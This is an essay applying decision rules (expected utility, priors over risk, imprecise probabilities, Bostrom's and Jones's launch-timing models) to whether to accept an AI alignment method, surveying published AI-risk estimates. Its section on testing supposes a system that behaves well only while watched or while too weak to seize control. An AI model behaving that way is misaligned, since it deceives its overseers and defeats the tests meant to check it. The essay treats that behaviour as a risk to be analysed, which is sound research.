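# Minimax regret, maxmin and robust decision rules for accepting an AI alignment solution

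## The decision to accept or reject, written as a table

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing between options whose results depend on facts the chooser does not know. The standard rule, expected utility, is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. This requires probabilities, so statisticians, economists and planners have built other rules for cases where there is no probability that everyone will accept. Maximin and maxmin expected utility compare options by how badly each could turn out. Minimax regret compares them by how far each could fall short of the best alternative. Robust satisficing is a search for an option that does tolerably well across many possible futures.

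A research team proposes a method that it believes will keep very powerful AI safe. A company's board, a regulator or someone else with the authority to decide must either accept the method and deploy very powerful AI in reliance on it, or reject it and wait while work continues. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe differ by factors of a thousand or more.

### Why tests do not settle the question

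In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) describes alignment as "making models pursue the goals their developers intend". An alignment solution is a method for doing this, such as a training procedure, a way of inspecting what happens inside a model, or a combination of such measures. The team can test its method only on the systems it has, but must decide whether to accept it for a more capable one.

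If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3 in 10,000. A rate that high would mean about 300 failures in a million uses. The bound also holds only for cases from the same pool as the tests. It does not apply to a more capable system doing work that nobody has given to an AI before, because those cases come from a different pool.

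More tests of the same sort may not help. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski starts from John Stuart Mill's remark that two conflicting hypotheses can both account for everything anyone has observed. For example, the method may have given the system the goals its developers intended, or the system may behave well only while people are watching or while it is too weak to get away with anything else. Both hypotheses predict a clean test record. Their predictions differ only for the stronger system, in conditions the testers have not created. Manski studies this kind of uncertainty, which remains even when the sample grows without limit. Someone could remove it by assuming that the stronger system will behave like the weaker one, but Manski calls that wishful extrapolation if nothing supports the assumption.

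The test that would separate the two hypotheses most cleanly is to give the stronger system a real opportunity to seize control, which amounts to deploying it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier group of AI researchers who make a similar point, that before deployment nobody can fully anticipate how a model will interact with a complex environment, partly because users find new applications for it. Tests are still useful because they rule out methods that fail and justify some confidence in methods that pass, though people disagree about how much.

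### Two ways to be wrong

Philosophers of science use "inductive risk" to mean the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The hypothesis here is that the solution works, so the decision-maker can err by accepting a solution that fails or by rejecting one that works. After the first error, the world depends on a powerful system that nobody controls. After the second, people go without the medicines, wealth and other benefits the system would have provided, for as long as the wait lasts.

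Manski gives a medical example with the same structure. A doctor can choose aggressive treatment or surveillance for a patient who may develop an illness. Aggressive treatment causes needless side effects if the patient would have stayed well, while surveillance lets the illness develop if they would not have. According to Manski, recognizing this tradeoff doesn't help the doctor choose without some idea of how large each side is.

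Mistakes can be harder to learn from in the AI case than in the medical one. Doctors see thousands of patients and find out about both kinds of mistake. A wrongly accepted alignment solution might leave nobody able to learn from it, and a wrongly rejected one can go unnoticed because nobody relies on it and sees that it works. Medical trials also commonly keep the existing treatment by default unless the data rule out the hypothesis that the new one does no better or worse. Applying that default to AI would favour rejection however harmful the delay, and that way of weighing the two errors needs an argument.

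### The numbers

The running example puts a value on each combination of choice and fact.

| | The solution works | The solution fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100 | 0 |
| Reject | 90 | 90 |

The columns are the two possible states of the world, and the decision-maker neither controls nor knows which one holds. Accepting a solution that works scores 100, the top of the scale, and catastrophe scores 0, the bottom. Rejecting scores 90 in both columns because a method that nobody relies on does neither good nor harm. This 90 is the waiting value, which means that waiting keeps nine tenths of the distance between catastrophe and the best outcome. The number is an assumption, and people dispute the value of waiting as well as the probability of failure.

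One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. If either option were dominant, we could choose it without knowing the probabilities. Neither is, because accepting is better if the solution works (100 against 90) and rejecting is better if it fails (90 against 0). The same is true if rejecting has any other value strictly between 0 and 100.

The table is crude, partly because it has no room for a partial failure. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). In the round of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert's chance that AI would kill more than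 a tenth of humanity by the same date was 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. Much of the harm these experts expect would therefore fall between 0 and 100, but the table has no values in that range.

The table also leaves out partial deployment, in which the method is first used by a few people or for a few tasks and the results are checked before going further. It also omits rivals, who can deploy even if the decision-maker rejects the method. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival in AI. If the value of waiting lasts only until the rival deploys, it will not stay at 90 for long. Gan also separates the hazard of advancing to a stronger model from the hazard that accumulates each month while existing models stay in use. The constant 90 in the bottom row ignores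 the second hazard.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

If everyone agreed on the chance that the solution fails, the decision-maker would face *risk*, where the outcomes and their probabilities are known, as at a roulette wheel. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from what is now called *Knightian uncertainty*, where people can list the outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. *Deep uncertainty* is broader and covers cases where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes.

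Approving a new drug is fairly close to a decision under risk. Carpenter and colleagues use the example of a drug that may damage the liver. Regulators know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, and mainly lack its frequency, which trials can measure. The table with an unknown probability of failure is a case of Knightian uncertainty, but the real decision involves deep uncertainty, because the parties also disagree about the 90 and about how advanced AI would behave.

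Carpenter and colleagues think that the uncertainty about frontier AI is worse than Knightian, because nobody can even list the harmful events that might be assigned a probability. The table can still be written, because its "fails" column covers every way of failing, including those nobody has imagined. But grouping them in one column doesn't help anyone judge how likely failure is.

### How far the published estimates differ

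The relevant probability is *p*, the chance that the solution fails given that the decision-maker accepts it. Published figures are instead estimates of the overall risk from AI, often called "p(doom)", but they are still the best available evidence of how much informed people can disagree in this area.

The largest set of answers comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 replies had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Even without the most extreme tenth of respondents, they ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The median was fairly stable across different wordings of the question.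 According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, it was 5 percent for three of the four questions about extinction or similar outcomes and 10 percent for the fourth.

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent on nearly the same question from the audience at a Harvard event, before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and more than two years of AI progress had passed, so the gap is not evidence that experts changed their minds.

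Estimates of the chance of catastrophe also depend on the question's wording and time span. In the 2026 expert panel, the median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period was 0.08 percent by 2030 if progress is slow, and 10 percent by 2100 if progress by 2030 is rapid. The second figure is 125 times the first, though both use the same definition of catastrophe.

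The published record is patchier for individual researchers and executives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compiles estimates from secondary sources, partly from Wikipedia. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) has another list, with the warning that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization or a loss of control to others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the exact words behind two of the best-known figures. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes a recent estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, and objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them.

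| Who | Date | What the number estimates | Estimate | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | listed in August 2025 | "doom", with no single definition | below 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | over 10% | Shendruk |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | reported in September 2026 | "doom", with no single definition | 10–20% | Axios |
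| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 2023 | "it turns out catastrophic" | 20% | *An International Agreement* |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | reported in November 2025 | something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization | 10–25% | *An International Agreement* |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | humans irreversibly lose control of AI during an 18-month takeoff at full speed | 75% | Gan |
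| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | reported in September 2026 | "doom", with no single definition | 99.99% | Axios |

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of about ten thousand from top to bottom. The top row is somewhat doubtful because it gives a figure to two decimal places, while Axios quotes LeCun as saying only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and that any guess is a wild one. Hinton, whose estimate is far higher, also calls such numbers wild guesses. Some well-informed people do not offer a number. The mathematician Timothy Gowers read up on the subject for *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) and was still too uncertain to argue for any position, though he noted that in some circles 30 percent within five years is not extreme. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, spoke of "meaningful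 risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Some of the disagreement may arise because people are answering different questions. But the 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey all responded to the same wording, and their answers still covered the whole scale.

Asking language models doesn't help either. Kauk put the survey question to 241 of them in November 2026 and got a median of 10 percent, with nine tenths of the models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, which includes published expert polls, and choices their developers made in aligning them, so their agreement may not supply the consensus that humans lack. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) had already warned organisations against relying on language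 models for such judgements, because deep uncertainty limits how accurate any tool can be.

### From overall risk to the number the decision needs

None of these figures is *p*, and there is no simple way to convert them to it. An overall estimate covers every path to disaster, including people using obedient AI as a weapon, which an alignment solution does not prevent. It also averages over futures in which nobody accepts this method, and it does not reflect which tests the method has passed.

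Two people who both put the overall risk at 5 percent in a survey could still give a decision-maker opposite advice. Suppose the first thinks there is a 10 percent chance that anyone will ever deploy on the strength of this method, and sees no danger otherwise. Then *p* must be 50 percent, since 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The second thinks such a deployment is 90 percent likely and perfectly safe, so *p* is zero. The second person's 5 percent comes entirely from the remaining 10 percent of cases, in which somebody deploys without the method and causes a catastrophe half the time.

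Safety work can also change the figure a lot. In Gan's model, which takes its scenario from the AI Futures Project's judgments, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. It can fall to 8 percent if the lab starts later and uses the freed compute for safety research, but this depends on how productive the research is, which nobody has measured.

A decision-maker who cannot settle on a single value for *p* may still be willing to say that it lies within some range. Two illustrative ranges are used here, the *narrow set* from 0.01 to 15 percent and the *wide set* from 0.01 to 50 percent. Neither is an estimate or based on a survey or forecast of *p*. The upper end is 1,500 times the lower end in the narrow set and 5,000 times in the wide set, which is about the scale of disagreement in the published figures for overall risk. Both sets have the same lower end, so if a rule leads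 to different decisions for the two sets, the difference comes from the values of *p* above 15 percent.

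## Expected utility with a single probability

Suppose the decision-maker can settle on one value for *p*. Accepting scores 100 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 with probability *p*, so its expected utility is 100 × (1 − *p*). Rejecting scores *r*, the waiting value, in either state. Accepting is therefore better when 100 × (1 − *p*) is greater than *r*, which rearranges to:

*p* < 1 − *r*/100

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which is 10 percent when *r* is 90. Accepting then has an expected utility of 95 if *p* is 5 percent, which is better than waiting, and 85 if *p* is 15 percent, which is worse.

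Two people who agree that *p* is 5 percent can still disagree about what to do. If one values waiting at 90 and the other at 99, the second person's break-even probability is 1 percent, so the first accepts and the second rejects. An apparent disagreement about how dangerous AI is may therefore be a disagreement about how much is lost by waiting.

### What waiting is worth

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the stakes in years of life for people alive now. He assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 −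 *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 percent.

This is the break-even formula with a very low waiting value, since 40 is 2.9 percent of 1,400. If superintelligence brought just 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33 percent. The threshold is much lower for someone who cares mainly about the long future. A 100-year delay removes one part in 10,000 of a future lasting a million years, so if waiting loses nothing else, the waiting value is 99.99.

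| What the decision-maker counts | Waiting value | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for existing people, 40 without superintelligence and 1,400 with it | 2.9 | 97.1% |
| The same, but 60 years with it | 66.7 | 33.3% |
| The running example | 90 | 10% |
| A long future, of which delay costs one part in 10,000 | 99.99 | 0.01% |

In the top row, every value of *p* in the wide set is below 97 percent, so everyone accepts. In the bottom row, no value in either set is below 0.01 percent, so nobody has a reason to accept. The disagreement about *p* affects the decision only for waiting values between these two.

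Some people name a threshold directly. Häggström (2025) reports in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter". Aaronson sets his own at 2 percent, because AI might save humanity from other threats. That would correspond to a waiting value of 98. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately, since the risks add up. At 2 percent per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

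Bostrom's 97 percent also needs care, because it comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. In the running example, people who reject one method can still work on a better one. On Bostrom's figures, a one-year wait followed by a launch that cannot fail would give existing people about 1,366 years on average, since about 2.5 percent of them would die during the year. The waiting value would be 97.6 and the break-even probability 2.4 percent. A ten-year wait would raise the break-even probability to 21.5 percent. The running example's waiting value of 90 corresponds to a wait of about four years and four months before such a launch.

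### Choosing a launch date

No launch can be guaranteed safe, so Bostrom also models safety that improves gradually. Until launch, people die at a constant rate that gives them an average of 40 more years to live. Each year of safety work cuts the probability of a catastrophic launch by a fixed proportion. Waiting another year makes the launch safer for those who live to see it, but some people die during that year.

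Expected years of life are highest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to a particular level:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105 and the wait should end when the risk reaches 18.6 percent. If it removes half each year, the threshold is 3.4 percent. The starting risk affects the length of the wait but not the threshold.

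In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay is 8.1 months for a starting risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years for 50 percent. If safety work makes no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately even at a starting risk of 95 percent, but never to launch at 99 percent.

When safety progress is slow, these answers are sensitive to how years of life are valued, even if the risk estimates stay the same. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety work that removes only a hundredth of it each year, it is best to launch immediately if all years of life count equally. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, so that later years count for less, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, immediate launch is best again. If extra years of life also have diminishing returns, it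 is best to wait 4.4 years.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a lab has a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, typically for months or a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by driving AI development into secret programmes.

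In another version, the decision-maker does not know the starting risk and gives equal weight to seven values between 1 and 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Periodic tests provide some information about which value is right. The best policy is to launch early if the tests keep going well and later if they don't. Across eight scenarios, testing raises expected utility by 0.06 to 3.6 percent. In one scenario, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. These gains depend on test results tracking the true risk, which they would not do if the system behaved well only while people were watching.

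Bostrom cites an earlier deployment model, published by Binder in 2021, in which the danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as this background danger would lower it. If the background danger is 0.1 percent a year and safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, the launch should come when the AI risk is about 1 percent, against 18.6 percent in Bostrom's model. The results differ because Bostrom counts every death from old age as a loss from waiting, while in Binder's model humanity survives those deaths. A government that feared a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at an AI risk of about 9 percent, so the best launch time for one actor can be a bad one for humanity.

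### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks the same question with income in place of years of life. He supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society should then keep using the AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, where 10 is the ratio of growth to risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is currently worth roughly 6 times a year's consumption, and AI is worth using for a while. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the threshold is 5, which society has already passed, so it should stop immediately.

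If running the AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, how long to run it depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold with a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however high income rises. The best plan is then to run the AI for 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57 percent with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

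Jones's second model is closer to the accept-or-reject table. In it, society either adopts AI and faces a one-off risk of extinction, or does without AI. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with AI, which is the same as the break-even formula.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | Consumption growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
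|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 or 3, utility has an upper bound, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small extinction risk. Longer life can justify a larger risk, because a lower death rate reduces people's chance of dying and so directly offsets the added chance of dying from extinction.

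When Jones almost stops discounting the future, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent with a coefficient of 2 if AI brings only infinite wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because all future generations would live longer too. People who care about the distant future may not expect so high a figure. It differs from the 0.01 percent in the earlier table because Jones, like Bostrom in his first model, compares adopting AI with never having it, while the earlier figure is for a case where people who wait still get nearly all the benefits later. Jones notes that delay may be better if the risk can be lowered first.

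A decision rule can also avoid putting extinction and delay on one scale. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) has a regulator minimise the probability of catastrophe subject to limits on how much service an AI lab's customers lose and how late each new capability arrives. Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research on stronger models, and gets the same answer whether the risk at full speed is 75 percent or 25 percent. That choice therefore doesn't depend on *p*, but someone still has to set the limits, and setting a deadline of 12 months requires a judgment about how bad delay is.

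### Counting only existing people

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts people whose birth depends on the choice. In Häggström's example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. The expected loss rises to 10 billion lives if we include the 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom once estimated the Earth could support. Häggström thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act, so his case does not depend on future lives.

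In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the person-affecting view might be one component of a more plausible view. Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation also misrepresents existing people, because they want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and adding up years of life leaves these wishes out. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, and that the wish for the world to survive needs a separate analysis.

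One reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. These people would still expect to live about 1,000 years, so the case for hurrying depends heavily on giving almost no weight to future generations.

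Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the share of people who die. On that reading, the simple model implies that it would be better to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing should think a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is worse, because it could leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that 97 percent is only the point below which life expectancy rises, and that calling it an acceptable risk would be misleading. Jones acknowledges that his model makes the same simplification by treating the death of a tenth of the population like a 10 percent chance of extinction, and he says that dropping this assumption could lower the acceptable risks.

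Commenters disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and much further ahead for nuclear waste. Both could be right, since even a modest concern for the future is enough to lengthen the wait considerably.

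Other readers complained that the model omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. These would score below 0 on the running scale. If failure scored −100, for example, the break-even probability would be 5 percent.

A person-affecting view can also support caution. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, gives future generations no weight and still finds a strong case for spending on safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. In Jones's baseline case, where spending can remove at most half the risk, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade.

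### One number for a wide range of estimates

Even if everyone agrees that the waiting value is 90, someone must still choose *p*. When experts' estimates cover the wide set, from 0.01 to 50 percent, a decision-maker who wants a single number could start with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible values. A uniform prior spreads belief evenly, so the range from 40 to 50 percent gets about as much as everything below 10 percent. A log-uniform prior spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so the range from 0.01 to 0.1 percent gets as much as the range from 1 to 10 percent. The decision-maker could instead use the geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the two ends.

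| Single number | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a uniform prior | 7.5% (accept) | 25% (reject) |
| Mean of a log-uniform prior | 2.0% (accept) | 5.9% (accept) |
| Geometric midpoint | 0.4% (accept) | 0.7% (accept) |

For the wide set, whether to deploy depends on which of two ordinary-looking priors is used. Neither prior uniquely represents ignorance, because a person who is ignorant about *p* is just as ignorant about its order of magnitude, and a prior that is uniform over one is not uniform over the other.

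Given a prior over *p*, expected utility depends only on the prior's arithmetic mean. If the decision-maker gives each possible value *pᵢ* a weight *wᵢ*, the expected utility of accepting is the weighted sum of 100 × (1 − *pᵢ*), which equals 100 × (1 − the mean of *p*). Being sure that *p* is 5 percent therefore leads to the same choice as giving equal weight to 0 and 10 percent.

This gives high estimates most of the influence. Under the log-uniform prior on the wide set, *p* has only a 19 percent chance of exceeding 10 percent, but values above 10 percent contribute 80 percent of the mean. Similarly, if nine of ten equally trusted experts say 0.01 percent and the tenth says 50 percent, the mean is 5 percent. It hardly changes if the nine lower their estimates to one in a trillion, but if the tenth becomes certain of failure, the mean passes 10 percent and the decision-maker should reject.

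This result follows from giving the tenth expert the same weight as the others, though it may look like a flaw. A one-in-ten chance that catastrophe is certain amounts to a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The decision-maker can avoid this conclusion only by trusting that expert less than the others.

The same issue arises with real surveys. If the answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers had been estimates of *p*, their median of 5 percent would favour accepting the solution and their mean of 16.2 percent would favour rejecting it. The median limits the influence of a few people who answer 100 percent to make a point, but it also limits the influence of a large minority with good reasons for their answers.

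Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds. If two experts put the chance of failure at 0.01 percent and 50 percent, this gives about 1 percent, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 25 percent. One argument for the geometric method is that the result is the same whether the experts update on new evidence before the decision-maker combines their views or the decision-maker updates the combined estimate afterwards. Suppose a working method always passes a certain test and a failing one passes half the time. After a pass, the arithmetic mean is 16.7 percent if the experts update first, but 14.3 percent if the decision-maker averages first. The geometric method gives about 0.5 percent either way.

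A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the weights should change too. The optimist was almost certain of a pass and the pessimist gave it only 75 percent, so the pass is a reason to trust the optimist a little more. With that correction, both routes give 14.3 percent. Geometric averaging has its own problem, because a single answer of exactly 0 makes the result 0 unless someone else answers 100, in which case there is no result. In the 2023 survey some people answered 0 and others 100, so the geometric mean of their odds does not exist.

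Which method is better depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them has the right model and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is the natural choice. If they all have the same evidence and differ because of random errors in judging the odds, a geometric average may cancel some of the errors. But a decision-maker who has adopted a log-uniform prior should use its mean, not its geometric midpoint. With a waiting value of 99, the break-even probability is 1 percent, so the midpoint of 0.7 percent would favour accepting when the mean of 5.9 percent implies they should reject.

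### The case for having one number

The classic argument for a single probability comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage starts with a person's preferences between acts, without assuming any probabilities. Each act leads to some consequence in every possible state of the world, and he proposes conditions that the preferences should meet. One is that the person can rank any two acts and that the rankings never form a cycle. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event does not happen, the choice between them should depend only on their consequences when it does.

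The principle is attractive in the AI case. Suppose a rival may already have a system ready to deploy, and that if it does, accepting and rejecting the alignment solution would lead to the same result. The decision-maker can then compare the options on the assumption that the rival is not ready. It shouldn't matter how good or bad the result would be if the rival were ready, since the decision can't affect it.

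Savage proved that anyone who meets these conditions and a few more technical ones chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Their preferences determine the probabilities uniquely and the utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so setting catastrophe at 0 and the best outcome at 100 doesn't affect which option they choose.

The complete-class theorems, which go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, provide a second argument. They concern policies for responding to evidence. Under suitable conditions, any policy that no other policy dominates is either the best one for some prior or a limit of such policies. Take a test that a working method passes 90 percent of the time and a failing one passes 50 percent of the time. The decision-maker has four policies:

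| Policy | Expected score if the solution works | Expected score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 100 | 0 |
| Accept only after a pass | 99 | 45 |
| Always reject | 90 | 90 |
| Accept only after a failed test | 91 | 45 |

Accepting only after a failed test is dominated by accepting only after a pass, and no prior makes it the best policy. Always accepting is best when the prior *p* is below about 2.2 percent, following the test is best between 2.2 and 16.7 percent, and always rejecting is best above that. Someone who avoids dominated policies therefore acts like an expected-utility maximiser with some prior, even if they never stated one.

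Neither argument tells the decision-maker which prior to hold. Three of the four policies survive, including the two that ignore the test. Savage's conditions also allow one person to hold a uniform prior over the wide set and reject, and another to hold a log-uniform prior and accept. Coherence rules out choices that conflict with each other, but people whose estimates about AI differ by a factor of a thousand are usually not making that kind of mistake.

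Savage's first condition, that a decision-maker can rank all the options, may also fail. Someone who cannot say whether *p* is above or below 10 percent may be unable to rank accepting against rejecting, and the theorem then does not apply to them. A defender of expected utility can answer that the person must choose anyway, and that whatever they choose will fit some value of *p*. But a person forced to choose may pick an option without thinking it better, and a value of *p* worked out from the choice afterwards could not have guided it. Those who find this persuasive drop the requirement to rank all the options and represent belief by a set of probabilities.

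## Sets of probabilities and verdicts left open

A decision-maker who holds a set of probabilities for *p* keeps every value that the evidence leaves open. Philosophers call this an *imprecise credence*. The narrow and wide sets are examples, and someone can hold either without thinking that any value in it is the best.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses two coins to explain the main motive for sets of probabilities. One has landed heads about half the time in a hundred tosses, and nobody knows anything about the other. A person with a single probability would probably give heads 50 percent for either coin. A person using sets would give 50 percent for the tested coin but could give the whole range from 0 to 100 percent for the unknown one. The width of a set is only a rough guide to how little evidence there is, because plentiful but conflicting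 evidence can also produce a wide set.

Another motive for using sets of probabilities comes from bets that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if blue is more likely than red, so no single probability supports both. If the chance of blue is instead a range from 0 to two thirds, these people may be avoiding bets with unknown odds. They may also suspect that whoever offers the bet can fix the odds, which would explain the same choices without sets of probabilities.

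### How a set differs from a probability over probabilities

A person who weights each possible value of *p* still ends up with a single number, the weighted average. Someone with an imprecise credence doesn't choose weights, because the evidence doesn't favour one set of weights over another.

In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1999) distinguishes people who have a single probability but cannot say exactly what it is from people who are clear about their own views and regard several probabilities as permissible. More thought might help the first group. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni likewise distinguishes suspending judgment from distrusting a model or expecting to change one's mind.

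A small improvement to one option shows the difference between having no preference and being indifferent. If *p* is exactly 10 percent, accepting and rejecting are equally good, and raising the value of waiting from 90 to 91 makes rejecting better. With the narrow set, the same improvement leaves the choice open, because accepting is still better for some values of *p* in the set and rejecting is better for others.

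One commenter in the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* would first try a single probability with a note about how easily it could change. For example, a decision-maker might say that *p* is 5 percent but that one good argument could move it to 15. This tells others more than the 5 percent alone, but the choice is still based on the 5 percent, so the decision-maker accepts.

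### Three rules for sets

With a set of probabilities, each option has a range of expected utilities, and the ranges can overlap. The following rules exclude some options and permit the rest.

| Rule | When it excludes an option |
|---|---|
| Interval dominance | Another option's lowest expected utility is higher than this option's highest |
| Maximality | There is another option with higher expected utility under every probability in the set |
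| E-admissibility | Under every probability in the set, at least one other option has higher expected utility |

The statistician Peter Walley defended maximality, and Levi defends E-admissibility, where the "E" stands for "expectation". Maximality rejects an option only if a single rival beats it under every probability in the set. E-admissibility rejects an option if it is not best under any of those probabilities, even if different rivals beat it under different ones.

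Interval dominance excludes the fewest options, because it compares one option's worst case with another's best case even if they come from different values of *p*. Suppose the set runs from 10 to 50 percent, and the decision-maker can add monitoring that lowers the score to 99 if the solution works but raises it to 20 if it fails. Accepting is then worth between 50 and 90 without monitoring and between 59.5 and 91.1 with it. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits both. But monitoring is better at every value in the set, by 1.1 points at 10 percent and 9.5 points at 50 percent, so maximality excludes accepting without it.

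Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, applies the rules to six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 percent. Interval dominance leaves five of the bets, maximality leaves four and E-admissibility leaves three. Troffaes proves that an E-admissible option is always maximal, and that a maximal option always survives interval dominance.

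### Accepting and rejecting are both permissible

Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options. If rejecting is not best under any probability in the set, accepting must be better under all of them, so both rules exclude rejecting. The same holds with the two options swapped.

| | Expected utility, narrow set | Expected utility, wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 85 to 99.99 | 50 to 99.99 |
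| Reject | 90 | 90 |

The break-even probability of 10 percent lies inside both sets, so both rules permit either accepting or rejecting. Interval dominance gives the same result here because rejecting is worth 90 whatever *p* is.

Changing the waiting value often doesn't change the verdict. The narrow set leaves the choice open for any waiting value between 85 and 99.99, and the wide set for any value between 50 and 99.99. When the waiting value is 90, a set requires accepting only if all its probabilities are below 10 percent, and rejecting only if they are all above it.

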